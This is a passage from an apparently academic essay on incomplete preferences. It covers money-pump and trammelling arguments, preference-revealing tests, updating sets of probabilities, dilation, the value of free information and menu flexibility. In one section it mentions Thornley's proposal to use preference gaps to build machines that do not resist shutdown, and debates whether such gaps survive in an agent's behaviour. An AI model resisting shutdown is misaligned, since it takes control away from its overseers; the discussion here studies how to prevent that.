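| Status quo rule | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | (8.17, 6.50) |
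| Also swap A− for B and B for A | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 | (8.67, 6.17) |
| Also swap A− for B, and B for A with probability 1/2 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/3 | (8.25, 6.58) |

Always making the extra swaps lowers Kay's second score. Randomising keeps the chance of B at one third and moves a probability of 1/12 from A− to A, so she prefers randomising to the status quo rule. If she makes the random draw in advance, she then trades as if she had a complete ranking, with A either above B or no higher than B.

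### What the argument establishes

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. This is the pattern from the small-improvement test. They make two claims:

- If preferences are strongly incomplete, some random way of completing them shifts probability from a worse option to a better one.
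- If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function represents them. One can group together the options between which the agent has no preference. The groups then form a complete order, and numbering them gives the utilities.

They conclude that only a utility maximiser has no incentive to change its preferences. They describe their argument as informal and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

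The first claim holds only if the original policy leads to the third option often enough for the agent to shift some of that probability to other outcomes. This condition fails in the earlier case, where Kay starts with A−, can swap it for B, and then has an even chance of being able to swap B for A. Under the status quo rule she never holds B, so any willingness to take it makes B more likely, and no later swap can fully cancel the increase. Trying to reach A lowers her first score, so no random completion gives her something she prefers to A−.

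Wentworth and Lorell discuss other limits. If the two people disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both accept, although bets or insurance might help. The two people are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination makes sense if a designer, or evolution, adjusts a short-sighted trader's preferences in advance.

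A far-sighted pair would sometimes accept a pizza it likes less to swap it for a better one later. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utility of each pizza with the value of holding it, which includes what it might be traded for. This value changes as time runs out or new information arrives, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

### Replies from Thornley and Petersen

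Thornley accepts that the status quo rule leads to dominated plans, but denies that an agent with gaps has to use it. Under his Caprice Rule, Kay already swaps A− for B if she knows that she can then swap B for A, so a contract would gain her nothing. If she does not know about the second offer, she may miss it, but then she does not know of any loss that would give her a reason to change her preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* likewise denies that avoiding dominated plans requires maximising utility, because Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids such plans without completing the preferences.

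Wentworth answered that small decision trees leave out most of the trades an agent might be offered. Kay's random offers show how much this matters. If Kay's plans can include randomised policies, the Caprice Rule excludes the status quo policy because she prefers the policy in the last row of the table, so she gets the benefit of the contract by planning.

But Wentworth and Lorell are partly right. In any finite tree with known odds, if Kay can randomise between plans, every undominated plan has the highest expected value on some weighting of her two scores. While she carries out such a plan, she acts in a way that a utility maximiser with that weighting could. This does not require her to follow any particular weighting, or to follow the same one in the next tree.

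Thornley also doubts that committing a short-sighted agent in advance always helps. Suppose Kay must choose between A− and B−, and two situations are equally likely. In one, taking B− leads to an offer of A. In the other, taking A− leads to an offer of B. If she takes A− with probability p, her chance of missing a better version of what she took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always one half. Committing her to A− or B− changes only p, so it doesn't lower that chance. A commitment can help when one situation is more likely, but it can also help a short-sighted agent with complete preferences, so Thornley thinks the argument is more about the value of commitment than about gaps.

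He also admits that even if nothing pushes Kay to fill the gaps in her preferences, she may have no reason to stop someone else from filling them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist a change that would reverse this preference, because the change would make it choose Y. But filling a gap need not lead the agent to choose anything it now disprefers.

### Matching one run and matching what is permitted

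Anyone who watches Kay go through a decision tree once can find a complete ranking that fits her choices, for example by putting the outcome she reached at the top. Finding a complete ranking that permits everything she may do is harder.

Petersen gives an example in which no complete ranking can do this, even though the agent knows the whole tree. In Kay's version, she receives two vouchers, choosing first between A− and B and then between A and B−. Assume that the score of the pair is the sum of the two vouchers' scores.

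| First choice | Second choice | Total scores | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− | A | (19, 9) | Yes |
| A− | B− | (13, 13) | No |
| B | A | (15, 15) | Yes |
| B | B− | (9, 19) | Yes |

Kay prefers B with A to A− with B−, and has gaps between the three permitted pairs: B with A, B with B−, and A− with A. A complete ranking that permits all three must treat them as equally good. If B with A is as good as B with B−, then A is as good as B−. If A− with A is as good as B with A, then A− is as good as B. But B is better than B−, so A− would have to be better than A, which is false.

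### The three-swap test

Thornley describes a series of choices that could reveal a gap within a single run. Let B+ be an improved painting course with scores of (6, 11). Kay holds A and does the following:

1. She swaps A for B.
2. She swaps B for A.
3. She refuses to swap A for B+.

Suppose Kay's preferences were complete, transitive and unchanging, and she treated each choice as her last. Her first swap would show that she finds B at least as good as A, and her second that she finds A at least as good as B, so she would be indifferent between them. Since she prefers B+ to B, she would also prefer it to A and would have to accept the third swap, A for B+. The agent that ranks options by average score would make this swap too, because it values A and B at 7.5 and B+ at 8.5. But Kay has a gap between A and both B and B+, so she may refuse. If she does, she loses nothing over the series, because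 she ends up with the holiday she started with.

The test fails if Kay foresees all three offers. An agent that ranks A above B+ and B+ above B could make the same choices, because the first two swaps take it back to A. This objection, raised in the discussion of Thornley's example, is correct.

Adding a risk that trading stops after the first swap would not fix the test if Kay knows about the risk. It would give an agent that prefers A to B a reason not to give up A, but it would also give Kay a reason to avoid the pattern. Suppose a coin toss after the first offer decides whether trading ends.

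| Plan | If trading ends | If it continues | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the two swaps and refuse B+ | B | A | (7.5, 7.5) |
| Keep A at first and finish with B+ | A | B+ | (8, 8) |

The three-swap pattern is now a dominated plan, so a tester should use offers that the agent does not expect, whereas in tests for avoidable losses the agent has to see the whole tree. The tester could also give the choices to separate copies of the agent. If some copies take A over B, others take B over A, and some take A over B+, no single complete and transitive ranking permits all these choices.

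Even with unexpected offers, the test works only if the preferences are transitive. If they aren't, the coffee drinker may swap two lumps of sugar for one, swap back, and refuse three lumps, despite having ranked every pair. The small-improvement test has the same limitation. Van Hees and colleagues add that such arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only when the underlying preferences are complete.

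Charging for swaps makes the test more demanding. Suppose an agent refuses to pay a dollar to switch between A and B, or between A and B+, in either direction. If its preferences are complete and a dollar always has the same value to it, A is worth within a dollar of both B and B+, so B+ is worth at most two dollars more than B. If the agent nevertheless pays three dollars to upgrade from B to B+, no such ranking can describe its preferences. An agent might make free swaps on a whim, but this pattern requires it to care enough about the upgrade to pay three dollars while refusing to pay one dollar to switch between A and either version of B.

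### When permitted options disappear

Gaps might also disappear gradually as repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options. Petersen calls this trammelling, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines it for an agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality.

| What the agent knows about its tree | Does trammelling occur? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the tree | No | Conceptual argument |
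| It is uncertain, but assigns probabilities to the possibilities | No | Conceptual argument |
| Unforeseen choices arise, with no new outcomes | No | Proof for trees without chance events |
| Unforeseen choices bring new outcomes | It can, within a bound | Proof for trees without chance events |

Petersen and Eric Chen's conceptual argument separates what an agent may do from what it must do and what it actually does. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose the water. Similarly, if Kay knows about both offers in the single-souring tree and swaps A for B, she will refuse A−. This doesn't remove any option she had at the start, because the plan that ends in A− was never permissible.

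If Kay faces an unexpected choice that adds no new outcomes, everything that was permissible and is still available remains permissible. For example, if she takes B over A and then learns that she can choose between them again, she may take either.

New outcomes can change this. Suppose Kay swaps A for B thinking that this is her last choice, and then someone offers her A−. As before, she must keep B despite the gap between them. Petersen counts this as trammelling, since she never compared all three options when she made her first choice. Her options now depend on what she is offered:

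| Unexpected offer while she holds B | What she may do |
|---|---|
| A− | Keep B |
| A | Keep B or take A |
| An eight-day holiday | Keep B or take the holiday |

To state the bound, Petersen divides the outcomes into classes. The agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class, and has a gap between any two from different classes. With only holidays and painting courses, there are two classes. However the tree grows, the agent is guaranteed to keep a choice between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For Kay, these outcomes include the best holiday and the best course, because nothing she could have given up is better than either. If she could also choose hiking trips, and had a gap between every trip and everything else, the best hiking trip would stay open too.

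The proof assumes that both preference and comparability are transitive. Comparability is transitive if an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Kay's scores violate this second assumption when differences are large. A holiday that scores (4, −1) is worse than both A and B, so she can compare it with each, but she cannot compare A with B. The bound applies to the short lists of holidays and courses used here, but not to every option that her two scores could describe. Petersen also leaves out unforeseen choices in trees with chance events, but expects the main conclusions to hold there.

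The guarantee may also have little practical use, because it protects the best outcome in each class, and the agent may never be offered that outcome. If Kay has given up A and then receives only offers of six-day and five-day holidays, she will keep her course every time. Her memory protects her from a long series of soured offers, but it also hides her gap for as long as those offers last.

### Whether the narrowing happens at the start

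In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Dynamic Strong Maximality only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks one of several permissible plans at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth was interested in Thornley's proposal to use preference gaps to build machines that don't resist being switched off, and for that purpose he cared about what a machine does, not which other plans it could have picked.

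Petersen replied that picking a plan does not shrink the set of plans that were permissible. If Kay picks B from A−, A and B, this does not show that she prefers B to A, because she might pick A from the same menu another time. Indifference between A and B would fit this menu, but it would also imply that she always takes B+ from a menu of A, B and B+, when in fact she may still take A.

Wentworth then restated the question in terms of revealed preferences, the preferences one would infer from an agent's behaviour. He asked whether a capable agent's behaviour would keep revealing a gap in a world with many opportunities to trade. Petersen answered that choices seldom determine preferences, and that the point of inferring preferences is to predict what the agent will do next. His results gave him no reason to expect the relevant gaps to disappear, but he had not yet analysed an agent that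 combined his rule with all the conditions in Thornley's proposal.

I think Petersen is right about what the agent's preferences are, and Wentworth is right that this may not be enough for a designer. If Kay makes one plan for her whole life and nothing unexpected ever happens, the gaps in her preferences affect which plan she picks but need not show in how she carries it out. Someone who needs the gaps to show in her behaviour has to specify when they should appear and test her in those situations.

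## Responding to new information

A designer who wants an agent's preference gaps to show in its behaviour has to consider what the agent will learn as well as what others will offer it. Information often closes a gap, but it can also open one. An agent that re-evaluates its options after learning something new may turn down a bet it previously preferred to take. This problem is clearest when the gaps come from a set of probabilities, as they do for Elga's agent, which has a range of probabilities for rain.

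### Updating every probability in the set

Under Bayes' rule, an agent with a single probability distribution responds to a report R by setting the new probability of an event H to the probability of H and R together, divided by the probability of R. An agent with a set of distributions can apply the rule to each separately, dropping any that gave R zero probability. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, regard this as arguably the most natural way to extend Bayes' rule to sets.

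Suppose Elga's agent, whose probability for rain runs from 10% to 80%, is offered the bet on rain, which wins $15 or loses $10. The bet is worth between −$7.50 and $10, so the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it. The agent then hears a forecast from someone who predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. If the forecast is for rain, the range becomes 50% to about 97% and the bet is worth between $2.50 and about $14.30, so the agent prefers to accept it. If the forecast is for dry weather, the range becomes about 1% to 31%, and the agent prefers to refuse.

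Now let f and g be any two options, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the possible reports, exactly one of which will arrive. Assume that every p in the set gives each report a positive probability. Then for each p,

> E[f] − E[g] = p(R₁)(E[f | R₁] − E[g | R₁]) + … + p(Rₙ)(E[f | Rₙ] − E[g | Rₙ]).

For each p, the advantage of f over g beforehand is a weighted average of its advantages after each possible report. If the agent would prefer f after every report, then none of these advantages is negative for any p, and at least one is positive for some p. So the agent prefers f beforehand too.

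The same equation explains why an agent that uses maximality never comes to prefer abandoning an acceptable plan. Suppose the plan is to take f after R₁, but once R₁ arrives the agent prefers g. Then at the start the agent already preferred the plan that replaces f with g after R₁, so the original plan was not acceptable. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, gets a matching result for markets in which traders have Bewley's incomplete preferences. Under some updating rules, traders find it optimal to deviate from their trading plans, but updating every probability by Bayes' rule prevents this.

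The converse of the averaging result fails, because an option preferred beforehand need not stay preferred after every report. For example, someone who prefers to leave a waterproof at home may prefer to take it after a forecast of rain. With a single probability distribution, the option must still be preferred after at least one report, since an average cannot be positive unless at least one of its terms is. With a set of distributions, the preference may be lost after every report. Option f may have a higher expected utility than the alternative under every distribution beforehand, but a lower one under one distribution after the first report and under another after the second.

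### A report that opens a gap

Suppose an agent that values money linearly knows that coin X is fair. Coin Y has a fixed chance q of landing heads, but the agent knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Both coins are tossed, and the tosses are independent. A bet that pays 1 if X lands heads costs 0.4. Its net expected value is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 whatever q is, so the agent prefers betting to refusing.

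Before the agent decides, it can hear whether the coins match:

1. The coins match if both land heads, with probability 0.5q, or both land tails, with probability 0.5(1 − q). These add up to 0.5, whatever q is.
2. X lands heads and the coins match with probability 0.5q. If the report is "match", the probability that X landed heads is therefore 0.5q ÷ 0.5 = q.
3. By the same reasoning, if the report is "differ", the probability that X landed heads is 1 − q.

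Either report replaces an exact probability of 0.5 with a range from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call this dilation, which occurs when the bounds on an event's probability become strictly wider whichever report is received.

The report contains information about X, but the agent doesn't know how to interpret it. A match is strong evidence that X landed heads if Y nearly always lands heads, and equally strong evidence that X landed tails if Y nearly always lands tails.

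After a match, the bet is worth q − 0.4, and after a mismatch it is worth 0.6 − q. Both range from −0.3 to 0.5, so the agent has a preferential gap between betting and refusing whichever report arrives. At the start, its plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Value if q = 0.1 | Value if q = 0.9 | Maximality at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either report | 0.1 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| Bet only after a match | −0.15 | 0.25 | Allowed |
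| Bet only after a mismatch | 0.25 | −0.15 | Allowed |
| Refuse after either report | 0 | 0 | Excluded |

Refusing is a maximal option after each report, but the plan of always betting dominates the plan of always refusing. If the agent picks at random after the report, the arrangement is worth only 0.05 to it for every q, half of what the bet was worth without the report. This loss is milder than in Elga's case, because the agent gives up only an expected gain, whereas refusing both of Elga's bets gives up money for certain.

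Whether a gap appears depends on the size of the range. If q were between 0.45 and 0.55, the bet would be worth at least 0.05 after either report, and there would be no gap. A gap appears whichever report arrives only if the range for Y's chance of heads extends below 0.4 and above 0.6, because the bet is favourable by a margin of 0.1.

If the agent refuses to bet after a match, that alone doesn't show a fault, because the agent may have planned to bet after a mismatch. To detect the dominated plan, a tester has to report a match to one copy of the agent and a mismatch to another.

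### Why free information normally helps

An agent that maximises its worst expected value risks this loss and will also pay to avoid the report. After either report, betting has a worst expected value of −0.3 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. Looking ahead, it values hearing the report at 0. If it pays δ to remain ignorant, it will bet, which is worth 0.1 − δ. It will therefore pay up to 0.1 not to learn whether the coins match.

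This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which implies that an expected-utility maximiser never has to pay to avoid free information. Information is free in Good's sense if learning it costs nothing and doesn't change the acts available to the agent or their outcomes.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Here x(j, k) is the expected utility of act j after report k, multiplied by the probability of that report.

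- Without the report, the agent must choose one act for all cases. It gets the largest total that any single act achieves, max over j of Σₖ x(j, k).
- With the report, it can choose the best act for each case separately. It gets Σₖ of the largest x(j, k) for that report.

Let j* be the best act without the report. For every report k, the largest x(j, k) is at least x(j*, k). Summing over all the reports shows that the agent does at least as well with the report as without it. It does better if some report would lead it to switch to an act with higher expected utility.

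If the agent knew that q was 0.9, for example, it would bet after hearing that the coins match, with an expected gain of 0.5, and refuse after hearing that they differ, with a gain of 0. Each report has a probability of one half, so the agent's expected gain is 0.25 if it hears the report before choosing and 0.1 if it bets without it. Hearing that the coins differ would still lower its expected gain from 0.1 to 0, but this is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the value of the report before it arrives.

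Good's theorem applies only if the information is free and the agent is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Bradley and Steele describe someone who is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk, and is offered the chance to hear who the murderer is before choosing. Turning the offer down is sensible, because knowing the answer makes the reading less enjoyable and so changes one of the outcomes. The information costs no money but is not free in Good's sense. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out Good's assumption about updating. Someone who doubts that they will update by Bayes' rule may be rationally required to reject free and relevant information, because they may misuse it.

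The worst-case agent has a similar reason to avoid the report, since it foresees that after hearing the report it will refuse a bet it now wants to take. Siniscalchi observes that a sophisticated agent whose preferences conflict over time may forgo free information because doing so also limits its later options. On this account, the agent avoids the report only to limit its later options, and would not object to hearing it if it could instruct someone else to place the bet whatever the report was.

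### A committee that disagrees

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such cases in their 2008 article *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, which includes a decision problem close to the one Bradley and Steele use. In Bradley and Steele's version, two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white in total, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 or losing 1, and can learn which urn was selected before betting. The bet is worth exactly 1 before the agent learns this and anywhere from −1 to 3 afterwards, so the worst-case agent pays up to 1 not to learn which urn it is.

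Good's theorem applies to each probability distribution in a set, but this does not show that an agent with a set should never avoid free information. The distributions can agree on the value of a report while supporting different plans for using it. For coin Y, the report is worth 0.25 if q is 0.1, because hearing it lets the agent bet only after a mismatch, and it is also worth 0.25 if q is 0.9, because the agent can bet only after a match.

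Bradley and Steele reply that each member values the report this highly only by assuming that the member will make the later choice, when in fact the committee will. If the committee follows the worst-case rule, it will refuse after either report, so every member values the report at 0 and agrees to pay to avoid it.

With maximality, the members cannot predict the later choice, because both moves are acceptable after either report. Bradley and Steele therefore let each member assign the report a set of values, one for each combination of later moves. For the member who thinks q is 0.1, these are −0.15, 0, 0.1 and 0.25. The committee prefers one option to another only if, for every member, the lowest value of the first is higher than the highest value of the second. Under this rule, it has no preference between hearing the report and paying a little to avoid it, so it may do either.

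They prove that an agent of this kind is never required to avoid free information:

1. Take any member of the committee. After each report, the act this member considers best is maximal, so the committee might choose it.
2. One of the member's values for hearing the report is therefore the value it would get if it made every later choice itself.
3. By Good's theorem, that value is at least as high as the value of choosing without the report.
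4. The member therefore cannot rank every way of continuing after the report below choosing without it, so hearing the report stays acceptable.

E-admissibility gives the same guarantee, but the amount an agent may pay to avoid information is surprisingly large. In the two-coin case, the committee may pay as much as 0.25, because the member who thinks q is 0.1 fears that the committee will bet only after a match, which that member values at −0.15. An agent that pays 0.2 and then bets has an expected loss of 0.1, when it could have had 0 by refusing to bet.

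The guarantee also depends on how the agent looks ahead. Gustafsson's precautionary rule, if extended to plans with uncertain outcomes, forbids the agent to hear the report even for free. Hearing it might lead the agent to refuse the bet in both cases, which is worse than betting now, and nothing it might lead to is better than betting now. But the rule does not require the agent to pay to avoid the report, because betting after paying would be worse than hearing the report and always betting.

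### Keeping the earlier plan

The most direct remedy is to choose a plan before the report arrives and carry it out. An agent that is sure to do this can never lose from free information, since it can ignore the report and follow any plan that was available without it.

An agent that uses maximality never prefers to depart from its plan, so it only has to store the plan. Checking each move separately is not enough, because in cases like Kay's coin tree, refusing after a match and refusing after a mismatch each belong to some acceptable plan.

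A worst-case agent faces a harder problem, because after either report it prefers to refuse the bet, contrary to its plan. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff remove this conflict by changing how the agent updates. Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the probabilities in the set, depending on the event, the acts available and the act the agent chose earlier. In the two-coin case, it would be enough to keep only values of q of at least 0.4 after a match and at most 0.6 after a mismatch. The bet's worst value is then 0 after either report, so the agent can carry out its plan.

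The drawback is that the agent's beliefs depend on its plans. A match is no evidence against a low q, since a match is equally likely whatever q is. Yet the agent's range of values for q would depend on which bet it had decided to make. Tie-breaking by an agent with gaps seems preferable here, because it affects only what the agent does, not its beliefs about the coins.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent whose uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information, and show that ignoring it avoids dilation. For the bet on X, ignoring the report has the same effect as planning to bet either way. But it would be foolish to ignore information as a general habit. Suppose the agent can also buy, for 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if the coins match. The report settles whether this ticket is worth buying, so the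 agent must ignore the report for one decision and use it for the other. Comparing whole plans achieves this without a separate rule about when to ignore information.

### Changing the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prevent the conflict by requiring an agent's set of probabilities to be rectangular. Roughly, if the probabilities of the reports come from one member of the set, the beliefs after the first report from another, and the beliefs after the second from a third, the combination must also belong to the set.

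The two-coin set is not rectangular. The member with q = 0.1 gives X a 10% chance of heads after a match, and the member with q = 0.9 gives X a 10% chance after a mismatch, but no member has both beliefs. If the designer adds a member with both, it gives X a 10% chance of heads whatever the report, and so a 10% chance beforehand. The opposite combination gives X a 90% chance.

Once the set contains all such combinations, the bet is worth between −0.3 and 0.5 both before and after the report. The agent therefore no longer starts out preferring to bet, and instead has a preferential gap between betting and refusing. Always refusing is no longer a dominated plan, so permitting the agent to refuse after each report does no harm. The worst-case agent now refuses from the start and has no reason to pay to avoid the report.

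This works in general because of the averaging equation. Suppose that after every report, some member of a rectangular set ranks f below g. The set then also contains a member that combines those members' beliefs, and this member ranks f below g beforehand. So, unlike with the original set, if the agent prefers f beforehand, there must be at least one report after which no member ranks f below g.

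Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the set as a group of experts and add experts until the group forms the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. They report that rectangularity is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency for preferences that maximise the worst expected value.

In the two-coin case, the new experts hold opinions that nobody had a reason to hold, such as giving X a 10% chance of heads when the agent knew that X was fair. The enlarged set also depends on which report the agent expects. If the agent expected to hear only how Y landed, the original set would already satisfy the requirement as far as X is concerned, because Y's result is not evidence about X. Whether X counts as fair would then depend on what someone planned to announce. Shrinking the set is no better, because the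 only rectangular sets inside the original one contain a single value of q, and the agent does not know q.

Rectangularity makes more sense when the combinations are real possibilities. Suppose an agent has two measuring instruments, each with an unknown bias, and a coin toss determines which one it uses. The agent can't infer one instrument's bias from the other's, so both may be unfavourable. The full set of combinations therefore describes what the agent knows, unlike in the two-coin case, where a single unknown number fixes both sets of beliefs.

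Updating by maximum likelihood, which keeps only the members of the set that gave the report the highest probability, can also stop new information from creating new uncertainty. Zierhut finds that it prevents uncertainty from spreading in his model of markets. It would not help with the two coins, because every q gives "match" a probability of one half and so none would be discarded.

Replacing the set with a complete ranking has its own drawbacks when an agent knows very little. Giang's *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) studies an agent that has no information about probabilities but still assigns every act a value between 0 and 1. Giang requires this value to be the same whether the agent evaluates the act all at once or works back through the possible reports. Together with his other conditions, this implies that the agent has a fixed level *a*. An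 act is worth *a* if its worst outcome is below *a* and its best outcome is above *a*. Otherwise, it is worth whichever of those two outcomes is closer to *a*.

If a is 0.5, an act with possible outcomes of 0.2 and 0.6 has a value of 0.5, and so does an act with possible outcomes of 0.4 and 0.9. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, even though the second act has a better worst outcome and a better best outcome. Setting a to 0 or 1 gives the familiar rules that rank acts by only their worst or only their best outcome. A weighted average of the worst and best outcomes fails Giang's requirement, though it might seem more reasonable.

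### Accepting some aversion to information

Bradley and Steele start from three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free information is irrational, incomplete preferences can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for such preferences sometimes allows paying to avoid free information. They weaken the first claim, requiring that a rule never make avoiding free information the only acceptable choice, and keep the other two. Maximality meets this requirement, but the worst-case rule does not.

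They also argue that no plausible alternative does better, because a rule for imprecise probabilities has to give up either the ordering or independence, and giving up independence leads to paying to avoid information. The midpoint agent, whose preferences violate independence, is an example. Before the toss, it values the gamble at $2 if it will get the even chance on tails, but at only $1.55 if it will get $6.20 instead. Once it saw tails, it would take the $6.20, so it will pay up to 45 cents to choose without seeing the coin.

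The claim that nothing does better assumes that the agent will treat each later choice as a fresh problem. An agent with preference gaps meets the original, stricter standard in the two-coin case if it stores its plan. The plan of hearing the report and always betting is worth 0.1, and any plan that includes paying to avoid the report is worth less, so maximality applied to whole plans rules out paying. Someone who accepts separability has a reason to settle for the weaker standard, but a designer who has already given up separability to prevent trading losses does not.

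An agent can also value evidence in ways that do not concern sequences of choices. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that an agent with a suitable set of probabilities defers to its better-informed self, in a sense he calls S-Trust, and he takes this to be one way of valuing evidence. An agent can satisfy such a principle and still choose badly at a gap, so it does not replace a rule for acting on the report.

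### Preferences after a report

A definition that goes back to Savage, used in *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026), suggests that the report about the coins does not create the agent's indecision. On this definition, an agent prefers f to g given an event R if, before learning anything, it prefers "f if R, otherwise k" to "g if R, otherwise k". If the agent's preferences satisfy independence, it doesn't matter which option k is, because both plans share it.

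Under this definition, an agent with a set of probabilities updates each one by Bayes' rule. For each p in the set, the difference in expected value between the two plans is p(R) times the difference in expected value between f and g given R. So the first plan has the higher expected value under every p exactly when f has the higher expected value under every updated p.

In the two-coin case, let k be refusing. "Bet if the coins match, otherwise refuse" is worth between −0.15 and 0.25, while never betting is worth 0. The agent therefore has a gap between these plans from the start, and the report only reveals it. The sweetened box case follows the same pattern, with tastes in place of beliefs. Kay prefers that box even though she would have a gap however the coin landed.

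The definition fails for the worst-case agent because its preference after a match depends on k. If k is refusing, the agent prefers to refuse after a match, because betting only after a match has a worst value of −0.15. If k is betting, it prefers to bet after a match, because always betting is worth 0.1 while betting only after a mismatch has a worst value of −0.15. In earlier work on consistent planning, Siniscalchi deals with this by having the agent rank whole decision trees instead of plans. The worst-case agent is indifferent between hearing the report and then choosing freely and hearing it and then having to refuse, but it would rather be committed to betting. Together, these attitudes show that it expects to refuse after the report.

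### Reports the agent thought impossible

Bayes' rule cannot be applied when every probability in the set assigned zero to what has happened. The results on planning with maximality exclude this case by assuming that every state has a positive probability. Siniscalchi's 2026 paper allows for events that the agent plans for despite being virtually certain they will not occur.

His example is a car maker in the early 2000s that can research battery vehicles, fuel-cell vehicles or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work. If research costs anything, the firm prefers to do nothing, however large the profit from success would be. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, it prefers researching either technology to doing nothing. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that gave success zero probability would then be indifferent.

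To compare two plans, Siniscalchi considers sequences of probability distributions that give the unlikely events small but positive probabilities and approach the agent's beliefs in the limit. The agent prefers f to g if, along every such sequence, f eventually has the higher expected utility. Different sequences can disagree, which produces gaps:

- If the firm has no view about which technology is less of a long shot, it cannot rank the two research projects. Doubling the profit from batteries doesn't help, and neither does multiplying it by a thousand, because along some sequences fuel cells are more likely to work by a factor that grows without limit.
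- Suppose the firm believes that if fuel cells work, batteries certainly do too, whereas if batteries work, fuel cells have only an even chance. Batteries are then twice as likely to work in the limit. If both technologies would earn the same profit, the firm prefers to research batteries.

A large enough improvement would close Kay's gap, but not the gap in the first case. Siniscalchi proves that any preferences satisfying his axioms determine a unique set of conditional beliefs, one for each event the agent might observe. The comparison rule described here is the least committal one that satisfies those axioms. A designer can therefore specify what an agent should believe after a surprise without making it sacrifice anything in advance for that possibility, but the agent will be unable to compare some long shots.

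Drapeau and Jamneshan (2018), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, build a model in which preferences are incomplete only because information is missing. Their example is a person deciding whether to go for a walk or visit a museum on a Sunday a month away. She has no preference yet, but she prefers the walk if the day is sunny and warm. The model assumes that for any two options, some possible information, perhaps very detailed, would let the person rank them. It also assumes that a preference given one event carries over to every more specific event, so learning more never makes comparable options incomparable.

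The second assumption rules out dilation by making the conditions for having a preference much stricter. Suppose the agent with the two coins knows that q is 0.9 and will learn whether they match. It would bet after a match and refuse after a mismatch, so in this model it has no preference about the bet beforehand, although the bet is worth 0.1. The first assumption does not fit every gap either. Seeing a weather report can settle the choice between a walk and a museum, but Kay already knows what the holiday and the painting course would be like and may have nothing more to learn. Whether an agent should wait for a gap to be resolved depends on which kind of gap it is.

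## Deciding when to keep options open

Kay knows what the holiday and the painting course would be like, but she may not yet know whether she cares more about time with her children or about painting. Suppose she will know by June. She can book one of the two now, or pay a deposit that lets her decide in June. A weather forecast is valuable because it lets an agent fit its choice to events, and waiting would similarly let Kay fit her choice to her own tastes.

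Economists treat this as a choice between menus, which are sets of options the agent will choose from later. The menu {A} commits Kay to the seven-day holiday, while {A, B} leaves both options open.

### What the larger menu is worth

Suppose each of Kay's two utility functions has an even chance of proving to be her own by June.

| Menu | If the first function is hers | If the second is hers | Expected value |
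|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| {B} | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| {A, B} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {A−, B} | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Keeping both options open is worth 2.5 points more than booking either one, so Kay should be willing to pay a deposit of up to 2.5 points. An agent that will always rank options by their average score would pay nothing, because it values a menu only as highly as the best option on it, which makes {A, B} worth 7.5.

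The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents for whom a menu is at least as good as every smaller menu it contains, and may be better than all of them. He showed that, under a few further assumptions, such an agent acts as if it had a list S of possible future tastes and valued a menu x at

> V(x) = Σₛ max U(s, d), where the maximum is over the options d in x.

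For each taste, the agent finds the best option on the menu, then adds up the results. In Kay's case, S has two members, and each U(s, d) is half of one of her scores.

The table also changes how a tester should read the single-souring tree, in which Kay gives up A and then chooses between A− and B. If she will learn her taste before the second choice, giving up A raises her expected value from 7.5 to 9.5. Giving up A is worthwhile as long as the probability that the first function is hers is below five in six. She may then end up with A−, but she has not followed a dominated plan, because she gave up a day of holiday for the chance to choose once she knows her taste. The tester therefore has to find out whether she learned anything between the two choices.

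If the gap will never close, the larger menu has no such extra value. In June, Kay will take A or B without preferring either, and she could have booked either one at the start. If paying the deposit makes each option a point worse, she ends up with A− or B−, so paying it is a dominated plan.

Suppose the gap will close with probability r, and Kay will value A and B at 7.5 each if it doesn't. The menu {A, B} is then worth 7.5 + 2.5r, so when r is 0.4, she should give up at most one point to keep both options open. This calculation needs more than a unanimity ranking because it uses probabilities for her future tastes and a common scale for the two functions.

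### Why consistency gives flexibility a value

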